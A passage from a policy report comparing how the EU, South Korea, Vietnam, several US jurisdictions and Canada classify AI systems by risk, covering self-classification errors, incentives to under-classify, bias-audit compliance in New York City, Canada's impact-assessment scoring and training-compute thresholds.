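Registration also matters for the future of the exemption. The Commission may add or change conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that other listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows this is needed to maintain the level of protection. A database containing the providers' reasons would have been an obvious place to look for that evidence.

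### How well people classify

Self-classification depends on providers being able to apply the rules. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers turned the Act's rules into a web questionnaire that led users through the definition of AI, the bans, the two high-risk lists, the Article 6(3) conditions and the transparency duties. Two legal experts checked the questions.

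In the first round, 11 employees each classified a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included software that detects fights from cameras on trains and a tool that highlights legal clauses in documents. Several participants misunderstood key terms and put their systems in the wrong tier. When considering the bans, for example, some thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Others struggled with "safety component", which has a different meaning in the EU's machinery rules. Participants sometimes gave answers they were unsure of and moved on. Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up survey, and five said they felt confident using the tool to classify a system.

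The second round had 67 participants, who worked alone while the software recorded their clicks. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about regulated products, which requires users to know whether any of about 20 EU product laws mandates an outside assessment. Participants rated access to an expert more highly than any other kind of help, but only about 9% clicked to get the expert's contact details. They used definitions and worked examples most.

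The study shows that misclassification happens even when nobody has a motive to cheat, but it gives no error rate. For the 67 people working alone, Schnitzer and colleagues report clicks and opinions but not how many reached the right tier. The study also doesn't establish whether mistakes tend to put systems too high or too low. People would place a system too high if they imagined misuse and too low if they overlooked a product law. The participants also had colleagues with legal expertise, whom they could not consult during the experiment, but a small firm may have no such colleagues.

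The researchers recommended an official catalogue of classified examples, and the Commission's draft guidelines now contain many. These examples should help with common products. They will help less with unfinished or multi-purpose systems, where participants struggled to decide what counted as "the system" before they could classify it.

A provider without a lawyer may turn to an AI assistant. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the Act to five specialised assistants and three general-purpose set-ups, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In part of the test, a simulated user challenged each answer to see whether the assistant would abandon it. Only two of the five specialised products consistently beat the general ones. The questions covered the whole Act, so the results do not measure how often an assistant would choose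 the right tier. They do suggest that a company should not trust a product just because its maker sells it for compliance.

### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission estimated in the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In a 2023 study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tested the draft rules on 106 AI systems for business use. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. Depending on how many of the unclear systems are high-risk, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, which is above the Commission's range in every case.

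These figures are not directly comparable. The Commission was estimating a share of the whole market, while appliedAI chose systems from business functions such as human resources and production, where listed uses may be more common. The appliedAI study is also out of date, because legislators later rewrote Article 6(3) and, in 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. But it shows how much the size of the tier depends on how providers settle doubtful cases. With 40% of systems unclear, their decisions could more than triple the number that carry the heaviest duties.

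The EU database will eventually provide better figures, since it will contain both high-risk and exempted systems. A high ratio of exemptions to high-risk entries in one area could mean that the high-risk list is too broad there, or that providers are abusing the exemption. The database cannot provide the overall share, because it will omit systems that providers believe fall outside the list.

### When it pays to classify too low

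A provider that cares only about money gains by putting its system in too low a tier if complying would cost more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. It breaks even when that chance equals the cost of compliance divided by the fine.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures draw on a study done for the Commission by the research institute CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. According to the study, a company without a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the Act requires, would pay an estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. At the top of their ranges, compliance and verification together would cost €14,500. Adding the lowest estimate for a quality management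 system raises the total to €207,500.

Under the Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk duties faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms too large for the small and medium-sized category that have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

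The following figures are an illustration with three invented firms, each of which would pay the maximum fine if caught:

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even chance at a cost of €14,500 | Break-even chance at a cost of €207,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million (small) | €60,000 | 24% | Over 100% |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | €4.5 million | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| €10 billion (large) | €300 million | 0.005% | 0.07% |

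The large firm is better off complying even if its chance of being caught is only 1 in 1,000. The small firm that already has a quality management system gains by cheating unless authorities catch about one offender in four. If it has to build the system from scratch, compliance costs more than the fine, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

That last result overstates the temptation, because a firm that is caught must usually comply as well as pay the fine. If it bears the full cost of compliance too, the break-even chance of being caught is the cost divided by the cost plus the fine. For the small firm without a quality management system, this is 78%. Legislators have also reduced such firms' costs by letting them meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. A firm may also lose far more than the fine if an authority takes its only product off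 the market.

Two other factors make cheating more attractive. First, authorities rarely impose maximum fines. If the large firm expected to pay 1% of the maximum, or €3 million, its break-even chance of detection at the higher cost would rise from 0.07% to about 7%. Second, an authority may struggle to prove that a provider misclassified its system on purpose. If it could prove this in only one case in four, the small firm with an existing quality management system would gain by cheating unless the chance of detection was at least about 97%.

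The Omnibus changed the calculation most for the mid-cap. Under the old rule, its maximum fine would have been €15 million, and its break-even chance at the higher cost would have been 1.4%. The new limit on fines more than triples the break-even chance. Legislators wanted to spare growing firms a sudden jump in their obligations, but they also reduced the penalty for classifying a system too low.

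The cost figures are from 2021, before legislators finished the Act, and nobody yet knows how often authorities will detect misclassification. But whatever the exact numbers, small firms have the strongest financial incentive to misclassify, because maximum fines rise with turnover while compliance costs are largely fixed. Small firms are also the least likely to have the expertise to classify correctly, so an authority that finds a small provider in the wrong tier will often struggle to tell whether the misclassification was deliberate.

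### Asking the ministry, or telling it

Two Asian laws also leave the first decision to the company but bring the government in earlier. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places heavier duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loan assessment. As enacted, it requires a company to examine in advance whether its AI is high-impact. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

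This suits the participants in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, who wanted an expert to consult on hard questions. An honest company gets an answer before it spends money on compliance, and the ministry learns which definitions cause trouble. But the procedure is voluntary, so a company that expects an unwelcome answer need not ask. The law's maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), which, by the arithmetic above, would do little to deter a company facing substantial compliance costs.

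Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk tiers, and providers classify their own systems. If a provider classifies a system as high or medium risk, it must keep a file on the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before the system goes into use. The ministry therefore learns of these classifications even when it has no reason to suspect a problem. It does not have to approve them, so the usefulness of the notice depends on whether officials have the time and skill to check it.

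| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies first | Provider | The company offering the AI | Provider |
| Contact with the state before use | Registration of high-risk and exempted systems | Optional request for confirmation | Notification of high- and medium-risk systems |
| Decisions the state may never see | That a use is not on the list | Any that the company does not submit | That a system is low-risk |

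The Vietnamese procedure covers more systems than the EU's because it includes a middle tier, but it has a similar gap, since a provider that wrongly places its system in the lowest tier does not have to notify anyone. The EU is stricter on one point. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must report that decision, which lowers its own duties. Extending this requirement to every system in the eight areas of Annex III would expose more doubtful classifications, but it would also bring in many harmless products, and the Commission has already argued that registering the exempted ones is too much.

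## Classification by effect on a decision about a person

Several American laws classify an AI system by how much its output counts in a consequential decision, one that affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education or health care. Under these laws, the tier of a CV-scoring program depends on how an employer uses the score, so one employer may have duties for a program that another can use freely. In the EU, the tier depends on the purpose the program's provider states.

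Classification by effect works well for general-purpose assistants. If a recruiter pastes applications into a chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot may influence a hiring decision, whatever its maker intended. But usually only the employer knows how much the ranking affected the decision.

### Four tests of influence

| Test | Where it comes from | What the AI's output must do |
|---|---|---|
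| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 act | Assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome |
| "Materially influence" | Colorado's 2026 act | Be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome |
| "Substantially assist or replace" | New York City's Local Law 144 | Be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors |
| "Principal basis" | US budget office memo M-25-21 | Serve as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |

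The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set the broadest test, classifying a system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The bill exempted narrow procedural tasks and some software that detects departures from past decisions, much as the EU exempts minor tasks.

*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) replaced this test. The new wording is slightly narrower, since an output that could have changed a decision but did not may fall outside it. The act's exclusions matter more than the change in wording. They cover advertising, search, fraud prevention, and tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Software that decides who sees a job advertisement is therefore outside the Colorado act, although the European Commission would put it in the high-risk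 tier. But Colorado does regulate tools for choosing tenants, most of which the EU's list omits.

Local Law 144 is much narrower, applying only to hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote the three-part definition in the table. Groves and colleagues found in *Auditing Work* (2024) that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

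The "principal basis" test, from an April 2025 Office of Management and Budget memo, binds only federal agencies. The memo requires them to test high-impact AI before use and assess its effects, unless an agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Because the memo refers to "a" principal basis, a decision can presumably have more than one. A system can still be high-impact if a human oversees it. The memo also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they document why a particular use is not.

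### One hiring tool under all four tests

Suppose a tool scores job applications from 0 to 100. A recruiter also reads and rates each application, and every applicant completes a work sample. The recruiter's rating counts for 40% of the total, and the work sample and the tool's score count for 30% each. The employer interviews everyone with a total of at least 60.

One applicant gets 70 from the recruiter, 60 for the work sample and 30 from the tool. The total is 28 + 18 + 9 = 55, so the employer turns the applicant down. If the tool had given 50, the total would have been 61 and the applicant would have had an interview.

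Both Colorado tests cover this tool, because its score changed the result. New York City's test probably does not, because the recruiter's rating counts for more than the score. The applicant could argue that the employer used the low score to overrule the recruiter's good opinion, but the employer would answer that it only averaged the two. If the employer were a federal agency, it could argue that a 30% share is not a principal basis, though the memo's wording is unclear on this.

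The result also depends on how the employer uses the software:

| Use of the tool | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | New York City | Federal memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone scoring below 50 before a human reads the application | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Supplies 30% of the total, as above | Covered | Covered | Probably not | Unclear |
| Copies work histories into a table, without scores | Probably not | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not |

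In New York City, a small change in the weights can determine whether the law applies. It would apply if the employer gave the tool's score 40% of the weight and the recruiter 30%, but not if all three factors counted equally, because the tool's score would no longer outweigh the others.

Formal weights can also understate a tool's influence. A recruiter who sees a score of 30 before reading an application may rate the application lower, so the score affects the result both directly and through the recruiter's rating. An employer could measure this effect by having recruiters rate a sample of applications without seeing the scores and counting how many results change, but none of the four tests requires this check.

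Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has required notices about AI and prohibited its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Act sets no minimum for how much AI must contribute to a decision.

### Looking for bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, so it offers the best available evidence of how a test of influence works in practice. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check the tool's results every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

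In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested how many of these audits and notices a job seeker could find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
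|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs. The students did not submit applications and would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers also included employers they already knew had published audits, which may have raised the share.

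The share of covered employers that complied could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all 267 employers with New York City openings, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that published audits. The study cannot narrow this range, because nobody outside an employer knows whether its software meets the three-part definition. Two employers could use the same product but have different duties because they give it different weight in hiring decisions.

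Wright and his co-authors call this "null compliance", a state in which outsiders cannot tell a missing audit from one that the law never required. They list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor or be withholding a completed audit. Or it may have notified applicants by email or post, or published the documents where few people would find them. A job seeker cannot tell the lawful explanations from the unlawful ones.

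The replies to the researchers' emails suggest that employers' own decisions about whether the law covers them matter a great deal. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The law does not require employers to publish this decision or their reasons. By contrast, a provider that claims the EU's exemption for minor tasks must at least register the product. One employer in the New York study used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

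### Favourable results and missing ones

The audits that employers did publish showed few signs of possible discrimination. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and his co-authors analysed were below 0.8.

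Employers may have published only their good results. Groves and colleagues interviewed people who worked in the new auditing market, and some said that many, if not most, of the tools on sale fell below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is testimony rather than a count, but employers have a clear incentive to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. At $1,500 a day, withholding the audit would cost at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

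Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies used software to track applicants. The gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because such software does not always score applicants and some of these companies may not hire in New York City.

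The analysis by Gerchick and her co-authors also weakens confidence in the good results. Many audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. The researchers found that, depending on what the missing data contained, the tools could often have breached the four-fifths rule.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The city has the power to investigate what researchers can only guess at. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how well the city had used that power from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

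Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department examined 32 companies and found little wrong. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Because all 32 companies were known to have published audits, both reviews missed the employers that had published nothing, where null compliance makes violations hardest to find. The Comptroller acknowledged in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

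The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools. Most of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Few applicants would have called at all, because people who receive no notice often don't know that software has scored them. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

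The Comptroller found that the law allowed the department to investigate on its own initiative, contrary to what Wright and colleagues had written, but that the department rarely did so. In its response, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to record complaints properly and to check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to study why complaints were so rare.

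Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The extra staff will help most if the department has them ask silent employers what software they use and how much weight they give it.

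### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 act went beyond notices and audits by requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system's impact at least once a year, with exceptions for some small businesses. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. He objected partly because it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent.

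The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis approved the replacement act. But its repeal of the old duties takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and the act does not separately suspend them for the six months before then.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act, for decisions from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
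| Deployer's risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice that AI plays a part in the decision | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal | Explanation of the AI's role within 30 days; correction of data and human review on request |

A deployer must offer human review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision. They must also consider the available evidence and may not simply defer to the AI. People can correct false facts about themselves, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Many insurers and health-care organisations are exempt from most of these duties or can comply by following other rules, although the act covers health-care organisations' hiring decisions.

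Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, defended the new one for its transparency. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes him saying that people who lose a home, job or health care because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". Businesses had complained that the 2024 duties were vague and expensive, particularly for small firms. An explanation costs less than an annual assessment, and a person can use it to correct a mistake.

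The main objection is that an explanation given to one person cannot reveal a pattern across many. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool gave them a low score, but not that it gives low scores to most applicants over 50. An impact assessment could have found this before the employer rejected anyone. Existing discrimination law still gives companies a reason to test their tools. The 2026 act helps by dividing fault between developers and deployers and by voiding contracts that would protect either from paying for its own discrimination. But someone must first suspect discrimination and bring a case.

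Null compliance could also recur in Colorado. A deployer decides for itself whether its software materially influences decisions, and it sends no notices or explanations if it concludes that the software does not. Colorado's lower threshold should make that conclusion harder to defend than it is in New York City. Deployers must keep records for three years, and the attorney general may write rules presuming that certain uses meet the threshold. This would be most useful for tools that score or rank people, because an employer would then have to explain why the score did not materially influence its decision.

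Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct a violation. Legislators provided $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028 until the start of 2030, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has filed and how many companies it has given time to correct violations. The reports need not estimate how many companies have decided that the act does not apply to them.

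## Classification by scored questionnaire: Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to sort its own automated systems into four risk tiers, called impact levels. A department adds up points for each factor that makes a system risky, and the total determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Only a few of the 65 risk questions concern how much a system's output counts in a decision, which is the main criterion in Colorado and New York City.

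The assessment is compulsory under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, and the secretariat is its staff. The directive binds departments, not companies, so the department that deploys a system is the one that scores it.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system must be scored if it makes or supports a decision that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that summarise a client's file for an officer, although Colorado's 2026 act excludes many such tools. Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, does not need a score. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada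 Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them.

### Who answers, and what the questions cover

The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program, a senior civil servant, is responsible for its assessment but doesn't have to fill it in. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show that a senior economic analyst answered the questions for one employment insurance system. The department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before the system goes into use.

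The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions as revised in spring 2025. Respondents state whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain and whether biases in its training data could lead to discrimination. They also rate how strongly the decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each rating. The mitigation questions cover precautions such as consulting the people most affected, logging each time an officer overrides the software, and giving clients a way to challenge the result.

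### The scoring rule

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated 28 May 2026, gives the current maximum for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
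| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

A system's current score equals its raw impact score unless its mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, in which case the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The maximum mitigation score is 77, so a department needs at least 62 points to earn the deduction. In one assessment published by the Government of Canada, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire, a raw score of 54 became a current score of 46 (54 × 0.85 = 45.9).

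The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

The bands leave small gaps. Level II ends at 50% and Level III starts at 51%, so scores of 85 and 86 out of 169 fall between them, and the official page has no rule for rounding them.

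### A benefits system near the boundary

Suppose a department plans to use software that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, with an officer making the final decision. In this example, which uses invented points, the software scores 11 for the project, 8 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 28 for impact and 26 for data, for a total of 87. Its mitigation score is 58, or 75% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction and falls into Level III.

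A few different answers would change the level. The table assumes that each step on a four-step scale is worth one point:

| Change to the answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 58 | 87 (51.5%) | III |
| Three effects rated one step milder | 84 | 58 | 84 (49.7%) | II |
| Duration and reversibility of the effects unknown | 83 | 58 | 83 (49.1%) | II |
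| Three more mitigation points | 87 | 61 | 87 (51.5%) | III |
| Four more mitigation points | 87 | 62 | 74 (43.8%) | II |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells respondents who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a precaution it is unsure about. For risk, however, it rewards departments for not knowing the effects of their systems. A department that has studied wrongful refusals may know that they harm people for years and are difficult to reverse, while one that has never looked can enter "brief" and "reversible", which in this example lowers the score by four points and moves the system down a level. Giving unknown risks the highest score instead would encourage departments to investigate them.

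The deduction also applies all at once. The first three extra mitigation points leave the current score unchanged, and the fourth lowers it by 13 points. With the deduction, a system with a raw score as high as 99 would still be in Level II. Departments have a good reason to improve their precautions when they are just short of 62 mitigation points, but little reason when they are far below or already above.

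### What rises with the level

The 2023 text of the directive attaches these requirements to the levels:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must make the final decision | A human must make the final decision |
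| Explanation | Published for common results | Published for common results | Given to each person refused a benefit or service | Given to each person refused a benefit or service |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | Treasury Board |

The difference between 84 and 87 points matters to someone whom the benefits software would refuse. At Level III, an officer must make the decision and the department must explain the refusal to the applicant. At Level II, the department may let the software refuse applications automatically and publish only a general explanation. The department would have to update its assessment before fully automating the decision, and the new answers might raise the score again. Adopting the safeguards required at a level does not lower the system's level.

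In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed stricter requirements for the lower levels. Departments would have to tell people about the automation even at Level I, and the assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at Levels I and II. The secretariat also wanted to stop letting departments publish a system's specifications in an academic journal instead of having the system peer reviewed. It doubted that a journal's reviewers would examine the technical and ethical questions broadly enough.

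The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* page describes the changes as improving transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring, but does not list them by impact level.

No score leads to a ban, since even a Level IV system can go ahead with the Treasury Board's approval. The secretariat's 2024 proposals included a separate list of unacceptable uses, similar to the EU's bans. One example was police action based only on an AI-predicted probability of crime. The official summary of the 2025 amendments does not mention the list.

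### What departments have published

Departments must publish the final assessment in English and French on the Open Government Portal, a federal website, before the system goes into use. They were slow to start, and early in the scheme the only assessment filed was the Treasury Board's own, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. By 2024, about five years after the launch, there were only 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department.

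These figures do not show how many departments broke the rules. The immigration department may automate more decisions than others, or it may be better at filing. A department that decides its software only follows legal rules publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or has broken the rules. Missing bias audits in New York City create the same uncertainty.

In November 2025, the government released a first version of a public AI register, which should make missing assessments easier to find. Officials drew on published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register, covers 409 systems in 42 departments. Many would not need an assessment, because they play no part in decisions about people or predate the directive. But a researcher could now pick a system that does affect such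 decisions and look for its assessment.

The directive's wording used to make late filing hard to prove. In the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found that the directive was unclear about when departments had to publish an assessment and did not require them to release peer reviews. The 2023 text requires departments to publish both before a system goes into use, though they may release a plain-language summary instead of the full peer review.

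That revision, made in April 2023, also addressed an earlier criticism by widening the directive's scope. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* (Reevely, 2021) had reported on a draft internal review that found the scope too narrow. People consulted during the third review also told the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to make assessments better and easier to find.

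Two published assessments of employment insurance software show that scores are hard to compare. Employment and Social Development Canada gave 27 points to a machine-learning system that sorted old claims for recalculation, which put it in Level II. A similar system received 30 points on a newer version of the questionnaire but was only Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. As a result, only the older system needed a peer review.

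A change in the maximum score probably explains this. If the bands were the same, 27 points could exceed 25% only if the maximum was below 108, and 30 points could stay in Level I only if it was about 118 or more. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the questionnaire produced it. In 2025, the secretariat increased the number of risk questions again, from 51 to 65, so a department that reassesses an unchanged system may get a different level.

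### The case for and against adding up risk

A published score is easier to challenge than most classifications. A critic who thinks a department has understated the harm of a wrongful refusal can find the answer, change it and recalculate the level using the open-source software. The EU's public database, by contrast, omits providers' reasons for claiming an exemption.

Like the German Data Ethics Commission's criteria, scoring can classify a use that nobody foresaw. The same answers always produce the same level, but two teams may answer differently because they can easily disagree about whether something is "moderate" or "high". Respondents must now explain their answers in writing, which should at least show why they chose one over the other.

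The weights are harder to defend. The secretariat explains that each question's weight reflects the risk it adds or reduces, but not how officials chose the numbers. The data questions are worth up to 55 points, more than the 52 for impact on people. A system with the maximum for impact and no other points would score 31% and be in Level II, where it could decide without a human. It would rank below a system with no impact points but the maximum for data, algorithm and system design, which would score 51% and be in Level III. Real systems are unlikely to score so unevenly, but the formula lets low data risk offset a severe impact on people.

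Adding the points also treats different harms as interchangeable. Several mild effects on people's finances, privacy and health can count for as much as one very severe effect on health, although few people would consider them equally bad. Canada could give severity more weight by placing any system with a "very high" rating for rights or health in at least Level III. But a single answer would then determine the level, so departments would be more reluctant to give the top rating.

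Each department assesses its own systems and may be reluctant to report a higher impact level, which would require more time and reviewers and limit what it can automate. The secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence. Departments must also approve their assessments, a duty the secretariat proposed in 2024, but approval does not ensure that the answers are correct.

Peer review is a more independent check, although the department chooses the reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. In 2024, the secretariat proposed that reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, which would help them catch a score that is too low. But peer review starts at Level II, so if a department wrongly scores a system into Level I, no outside expert has to look at it. The secretariat could close this gap by having experts check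 a random sample of Level I assessments.

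## Classification by computing power, revenue and designation

The EU's lists, Colorado's test of influence and Canada's questionnaire all classify an AI system by what people will do with it. A company that trains a large language model often doesn't know this, especially if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to adapt. To regulate such models before release, lawmakers need something they can observe earlier. The EU and the three states with frontier laws (California, New York and Illinois) chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The states also consider the developer's revenue, and the EU lets the Commission designate additional models for its top tier.

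These laws also address harms that depend less on a product's stated purpose than harms in hiring or credit do. A model that can help people make biological weapons is dangerous whether its provider sells it as a tutor or a coding assistant, and someone could steal it before it has any customers. New York's definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers developing and storing a model as well as using it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

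### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters, for a total of about six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, developers usually count only those.

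| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | States' line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

The models in the table are close to real ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 6.3 × 10^24 training operations for a version of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B. The developer of the larger model in the table would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations.

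The provider of the smaller model still has basic duties in the EU on documentation and copyright. These duties apply to general-purpose models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computing went into it.

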